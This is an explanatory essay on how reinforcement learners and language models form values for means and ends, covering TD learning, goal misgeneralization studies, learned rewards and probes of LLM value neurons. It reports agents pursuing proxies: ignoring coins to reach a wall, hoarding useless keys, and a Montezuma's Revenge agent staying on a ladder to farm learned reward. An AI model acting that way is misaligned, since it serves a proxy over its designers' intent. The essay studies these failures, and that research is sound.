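Suppose state A always leads to state B, and leaving B brings a reward of 10 and ends the run. Both values start at 0, α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and the program updates A before B.

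| After run | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 10 | 8.90 | 9.99 |
| Limit | 9 | 10 |

The first run changes only B's value, because B was still worth 0 when the program updated A. On the second run, A's value moves halfway from 0 to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so it becomes 2.25. A never brings a reward itself, and has value only because B follows it.

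The values also fall in this order. If the reward stops after the values reach 9 and 10, three more runs lower B to 1.25 but A only to 4.5, so the program would still choose A over a state with a sure value of 4.

The program could instead wait for the end of each run and move A towards the discounted reward it got. In this example that would be faster, since the first run would already raise A to 4.5. Using the next estimate helps when luck plays a part. Suppose B leads to 10 half the time and to nothing otherwise, and the program has learned from hundreds of runs that B is worth about 5. It now reaches B from a new state, C. Waiting for the result would move C towards either 9 or 0, while using B's stored value would move it towards 4.5, which is the right average, although any error in B's value also carries over to C.

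### Learning from features

A chess program that kept a separate value for each position would rarely meet the same one twice after the opening. It has to apply what it learns from one position to others. It can do this by estimating values from features, such as its lead in bishops, ΔB, and its lead in pawns, ΔP:

V = w_B · ΔB + w_P · ΔP

Shannon set weights like these by hand. A program can learn them from results by adding α × error × feature to each weight. Suppose a win counts as 1, both weights start at 0 and α is 0.1. The program wins from a position where it is a bishop ahead and a pawn behind. Its estimate was 0, so the error is 1. w_B rises to 0.1 and w_P falls to −0.1, as if being a pawn behind had helped. The program then wins from a position where it is a pawn ahead and otherwise level. Its estimate was −0.1, so the error is 1.1 and w_P rises to 0.01. Over many games, the weights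 come to reflect how much each lead contributes to winning.

Each game a chess program learns from also changes its estimate for every position where one side has an extra bishop or pawn, including positions it has never seen. A neural network can form its own features as it learns, and it gains most from those that predict results in many situations. Being ahead in material is a useful feature because it affects the result of nearly every game, whereas an exact arrangement of the pieces may never occur again.

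This kind of learning can't separate two features that always occur together. Suppose a reward of 1 always comes from a coin beside a wall, and each feature counts as 1 when present. Their weights start at 0, get the same updates and end at 0.5 each, so the program values a wall without a coin as much as a coin without a wall. If the wall counts as 2 instead, perhaps because it fills more of the screen, it ends up with four fifths of the value. The program predicts the reward perfectly in both cases, so further training doesn't change the weights.

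### Coins and walls

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when features that appeared together in training are separated. They trained one agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

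The agent had two parts, a critic that estimated the value of each state and an actor that chose the moves. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for images from different stages of the levels. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no clear difference. Judging by these estimates, the agent wanted to reach the wall at the end.

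The researchers then let the agent pass through the wall. All 114 times it reached the wall, it went through and kept going right, even though the critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall. In training, running right had always ended at the wall, so the actor's habit and the critic's estimates never conflicted. The critic helps to train the actor, but the actor chooses moves without using the critic's estimates. A value that researchers can read out of a network may therefore have shaped the network's choices during training without guiding them now.

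DeepMind's Atari program chose whichever action had the highest estimated value, and its internal map grouped Space Invaders screens by how much future reward the program expected. In a discussion of an essay by Kaj Sotala, a reader asked whether the program had any concept of a ship or a bullet, and remarked that human players would quickly adapt if the ship fired downwards from the top of the screen. The map doesn't show whether the program had such concepts, because the program could have grouped the screens using features that work only for the usual layout.

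### Too many keys

Langosco and colleagues also built a game in which the misleading feature was a means to the reward, rather than a place as in CoinRun. The agent moved through a maze with keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key and was the only way to earn a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, while the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

Each key opens one chest, so the number of chests an agent can open is limited by whichever there are fewer of, keys or chests. With 3 keys and 10 chests, each key is worth one chest, and an agent that goes after keys will do well. With 10 keys and 3 chests, any key after the third is worth nothing. An agent that has learned a fixed value for keys will keep collecting them anyway, much like a person who learned the value of money when poor and still pursues it as eagerly after becoming rich.

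The agents did roughly this. They went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although they could use only half of them. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already owned, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues describe the agents' apparent goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

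The experiment doesn't show that the agents had come to value keys as an end. Like the rats that pressed a lever for a cue, they may have relied on a stored value that they had no chance to correct, since they met the new mazes only after training. Collecting surplus keys also did little harm at first, because it mostly delayed the reward. With the agents' discount factor of 0.999, a delay of 50 steps lowers the value of a chest by only about 5 percent.

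Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues rebuilt the game on a small grid in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) to test how much experience of the other kind of maze would correct the agents. Most of the training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests. They varied the share of test-like mazes in training from 0.001 percent to 10 percent. With ordinary training, the agents kept overvaluing keys until the share reached about 10 percent. The threshold was similar in a game where a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in one corner, but only about 1 percent in a game where the cheese was usually on a dish.

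Rare cases where an intermediate goal is less useful have little effect because ordinary training rewards the average result. Suppose an agent that always collects every key gets the best possible score in ordinary mazes and half the best score in mazes with few chests. If mazes with few chests make up 1 percent of the training mazes, the agent loses 0.5 percent on average, and training that stops within 0.5 percent of the best score may never correct the habit. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

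One remedy is to train the agent on the mazes where it has the most regret, meaning the gap between the best possible score and its own. The key collector has no regret in ordinary mazes, so a program that searches for high regret will select mazes with few chests. In theory, an agent whose worst regret is within ε of the lowest achievable will also be within ε of the best average score on any mix of mazes.

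The method depends on knowing the best possible score. When the researchers calculated it exactly and let the program create variations on difficult mazes, the agents handled the test mazes well even if only one training maze in 100,000 had surplus keys. The researchers then estimated the best possible score as the highest the agent had achieved in that maze, and in keys and chests the method did worse than ordinary training. An agent seldom scores well by chance in a maze with few chests, so the estimate was too low there and the regret looked smaller than it was. An agent that can't tell how well it could have done will find it hard to discover which of its proxies are failing.

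### When the reward itself favours the means

Langosco's agents learned the wrong lesson from a correct reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) considers a designer who rewards a means by mistake. More training then makes the agent better at the wrong thing. The paper shows that this mistake can happen when a program learns its reward from people's choices.

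In a common method, a person compares short clips of an agent's behaviour, and a program looks for a reward that explains which clips the person prefers. It assumes that the person adds up the rewards within each clip. But people also consider what comes next. Someone who prefers a clip that ends with a character on a ladder may like it because the ladder leads to a key, while the program concludes that being on the ladder is good in itself. In terms of stored values, the person judges a clip by

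r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + V(s_T)

where s_T is its last state, but the program leaves out the V and explains everything by *r*. Marklund and colleagues prove that if every comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, then with enough data the learned reward equals V plus a constant. With longer clips, the program learns a mixture of reward and value.

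An example with three states illustrates the danger. An agent waits in a common state. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching an intermediate state, which has a reward of −1. From there it can stay for any number of steps or go on to a goal with a reward of M. After the goal it returns to the common state.

With ε = 0.01 and M = 20, a full round takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the intermediate state 1 instead of −1. Under the learned reward, a full round earns 21, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. Staying earns more because the agent can reach the goal only once every 102 steps on average, even though the goal's reward is twenty times the intermediate state's. The agent therefore stays in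 the intermediate state forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

Marklund and colleagues point to an earlier Atari experiment where this seems to have happened. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed on the top rung. Collecting the key would have completed the level and ended the game, so the agent would have received no further reward. Marklund and colleagues warn that their exact definition of the mistake is probably too strict for real settings, and they leave a general theorem for later work.

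The example works only if the agent can seldom revisit the high-reward states and can easily remain in a state that has high value but little reward. If the agent can return to the goal quickly, the same error may be harmless. If ε were 0.5, a full round would take 4 steps and earn 5.25 per step by the faulty measure, so the agent would still go on to the goal.

The potentials that kept the bicycle agent from riding in circles would help here too, since an agent would gain nothing more by staying on the ladder. Marklund and colleagues cite a similar result by Knox and colleagues, who considered a learned reward equal to each action's advantage, meaning its value minus the value of the best action available. If this reward is exact, it leaves the best policies unchanged. In Knox's experiments, however, agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

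### Estimates inside language models

Developers also use learned rewards to train language models. A reward model is a network that learns from people's comparisons of answers to score a finished answer, and the language model then learns to write answers that score highly. The score of an unfinished answer is normally meaningless, because developers train only the score given at the end. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) proposes that the score at each point should estimate the finished answer's score, given the text so far.

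He adds two terms to the reward model's training, one that learns from the final result and one that learns from the next estimate, like the two ways of learning the value of A above. Ordinary scores taken in the middle of an answer picked the better of two answers 50 percent of the time, no better than chance, while the new scores did so 88.9 percent of the time. The final scores remained as accurate as before. A developer could use these mid-answer estimates to find where an answer went wrong. Adding them up as rewards would be risky, because a language model could then earn more reward by prolonging an answer that looked promising.

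A language model may also estimate its own success without being asked. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for such estimates in the hidden states of several models, which are the lists of numbers that a network computes at each layer. They trained a small separate network, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether the model would answer a question correctly. They used the temporal-difference rule, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The probe kept most of its accuracy when they removed more than 99 percent of the numbers, and they call the remaining ones "value neurons".

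The probe makes its first prediction before the model has written anything. Given one question that a model will answer correctly and one that it won't, the value neurons scored the first higher about 67 percent of the time, averaged over four models and two sets of questions. Question length alone achieved 62 percent, and for one model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, it was the better predictor on both sets. The probe may therefore be partly measuring how hard a question looks. Its predictions were considerably better at the end of an answer.

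A successful probe shows only that information about success is present, so Xu and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these neurons. They set the top 1 percent to zero in one early layer at a time and gave the model mathematics problems. Its accuracy fell from 75.2 percent to an average of 20.3 percent, while zeroing the same number of random neurons left it at 74.6 percent. Zeroing value neurons in one layer also made the model worse at other kinds of reasoning but hardly affected its recall of facts.

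The results show that these neurons matter for reasoning, but perhaps not because of the value they carry. Xu and colleagues note that they overlap with neurons whose activity is unusually large, and removing those may simply disrupt the network. The difference between reasoning and recall could also come from answer length. If the damage caused an error that ruined the answer at one word in 200, 37 percent of 200-word answers would avoid such an error, compared with 98 percent of five-word answers. Xu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. A more direct test would raise or lower the estimate while leaving the rest of the network alone, then check whether the model abandons a line of reasoning when the estimate is low.

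The researchers found other neurons that track the temporal-difference error, and named them "dopamine neurons" after the brain cells thought to carry a similar signal. In one example, their activity rose when a model found the key step in a problem and fell when it made a logical mistake. These signals can help select better solutions even if the model itself doesn't use them. When the researchers generated four candidates for each paragraph of a solution and kept the one that scored highest based on these neurons, accuracy averaged 72.3 percent across three models, compared with 66.1 percent for random selection.

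### Do language models value things as means?

An estimate of success on a mathematics problem is some way from valuing a promotion for what it leads to. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tests for something closer to this. Its researchers described two situations at a time to a language model and asked which it preferred. They put each question in both orders and repeated it, then fitted a utility to each situation that best explained the answers. In the fitted model, the chance of preferring *x* to *y* is

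P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where μ is a situation's average utility, σ measures how much that utility varies, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve.

To test for instrumental value, the researchers wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations and two final ones. One start might lead to the good ending 70 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. If the good ending has a utility of 10 and the bad one 0, an agent that values the starts only for what follows should give them utilities of 7 and 2. For each scenario, the researchers found the rewards at the two endings that best accounted for all four utilities, then measured how far the model's utilities departed from that fit. The departure shrank as models became more capable, but it remained large when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones.

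The check with unrealistic probabilities shows that the fit depends on how the situations are actually connected, but it doesn't show that a model works out the consequences. A model could learn from its training text that people speak well of both revising for an exam and passing it, and its preferences would then fit the real probabilities without any calculation. The value it places on revising would still be a stored value, but one that summarises other people's judgements.

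The method of asking also affects what the utilities mean. Each pair is presented in both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would appear indifferent between every pair. Indifference therefore looks the same as having no view. However, the researchers report that answers became more consistent as models improved. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples.

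Consistent answers needn't predict what a model does. In CoinRun, the critic's estimates were also orderly, yet the actor ran through the wall. When the researchers asked language models open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. That is evidence of a link, but both measures rest on the model's answers about imaginary cases. The models also date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. Researchers could test whether a language model pursues something as a means by giving it a task with a useful intermediate step, telling it partway through that the step no longer helps, and seeing whether it stops pursuing that step.

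### Learning what people value

A system that works for people has to learn their values as well as form its own. It needs concepts similar to theirs, because learners who group things differently can draw different lessons from the same examples. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. If its designers wanted lines, the agent had learned to group things by colour while they grouped them by shape, and training it on more yellow lines could not have revealed the difference.

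Even with the right concepts, a learner will meet situations that its examples don't cover. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) calls this the value generalization problem. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, yet he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He infers this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as health.

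De Font-Reaulx proposes that machines make the same kind of inference. If *o* is an outcome that affects other outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on, its value to a person is

V(o) = r(o) + Σᵢ Impact(o, xᵢ)

where r(o) is the worth of *o* in itself. The impact on *x* is the expected value of whether *x* happens if *o* occurs, minus the same figure if *o* doesn't occur, both calculated with the person's own beliefs. In the promotion example, the impact is 6.2 − 3.6 = 2.6.

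His example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want flu. Suppose flu has a utility of −10 for her and staying well 0. She believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 20 percent to 5 percent, and the injection itself is worth −0.3. The impact is −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5, so being vaccinated is worth 1.2. A machine that stored only the 1.2 could not predict how she would value a new nasal spray, but one that also stored her reasons could. If she believes the spray cuts the risk to 6 percent and it causes no discomfort, it is worth 1.4 to her, so she would prefer it to the vaccine.

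Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a person's reward from their behaviour, can miss this. Such a method may infer from Miriam's visit to the clinic that being vaccinated is rewarding. This is the same mistake as in Marklund's theorem, and de Font-Reaulx adds that it stops the machine from inferring that Miriam doesn't want flu.

The formula needs information that is hard to get. A machine that has only the information that an outcome is worth 5 to someone can't determine whether it is worth 5 in itself or leads to something worth 5. If Ruth had always gained friends along with rank, her past choices wouldn't show whether she valued rank in itself or for the friends it brought. The machine would need to observe her choosing a post that brought rank without company, or ask her about such a post. It would also need information about her beliefs. De Font-Reaulx asks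 what an AI should do for someone who smokes only because they wrongly think it is harmless, but doesn't answer the question.

A person's concepts can change as well. Sotala considers a physicist who learns that, in quantum mechanics, location is not a fundamental property of things. She still believes that stepping out of a sixth-floor window is dangerous, because the new theory doesn't change what a fall would do to her. Her everyday idea of location still helps her avoid injury and meet her friends. Sotala hopes a machine could handle a new theory in the same way, by keeping its values tied to the model of the world in which it learned them, but he says he hasn't worked out a rigorous way to do this.

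### When people haven't finished deciding

So far the machine has been learning values that the person already holds in some detail. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) is about an agent that may not yet know how much it values an option, because it has considered the option only in broad terms. The paper uses Jeffrey's theory and treats reflection as dividing an option into more specific versions, each with its own value.

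Suppose a person values a career change at 5, more than any alternative. They could join a firm or work alone. They expect that on reflection one of these will turn out to be worth 7 and the other 3, but don't yet know which. If they choose between the two at random, they get 5 on average. If they reflect first, they can choose the better one and get 7. Reflection is therefore worth up to 2 units of time and effort.

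London and Mohseni prove that, when reflection takes no time or other resources, its expected benefit is positive under two main conditions. The agent must be uncertain about what it will find, and the value it now gives the option must equal the value it expects, on average, to give the option after reflecting. The agent must also be able to choose between the more specific versions of the option. If an employer will decide which version the person gets after they accept, the person can tell the two versions apart and still expect the same average of 5.

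The condition about averages can fail when someone else guides the reflection. If Ruth knew that her friend would ask only about her lonely childhood, she could predict that she would come to value the post less. The value she places on it now would then differ from the average value she expects to place on it after the conversation, and the theorem would no longer guarantee that the conversation helped her. A machine that can predict how its questions will change people's minds would create the same problem on a larger scale.

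London and Mohseni also apply the idea to conflicts. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange, and each thinks whatever one gains the other must lose. On reflection, the arborist realises she wants the seeds, and the baker realises he wants the rind for his pastries. They can divide the fruit so that both get nearly everything they care about. London and Mohseni argue that when both sides reflect, a pure conflict will typically become one where both can gain. A game is a pure conflict only if one side's gain exactly matches the other's loss in every outcome, and this match is unlikely to survive once both sides value the outcomes in more detail.

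In London and Mohseni's account, it is hard to separate what the arborist learned about her values from what she learned about her options, because she first valued "dividing the orange" as a whole and only later valued the different ways of dividing it. She may have wanted seeds all along and simply noticed a new way to get them. Either way, an assistant that had watched her compete for rare fruit would have recorded a high value for oranges and bid for the whole one. If she had never had to choose between seeds and rind, the assistant could not have learned from her past behaviour to offer the baker the rind, and would have had to ask her what she wanted the orange for.
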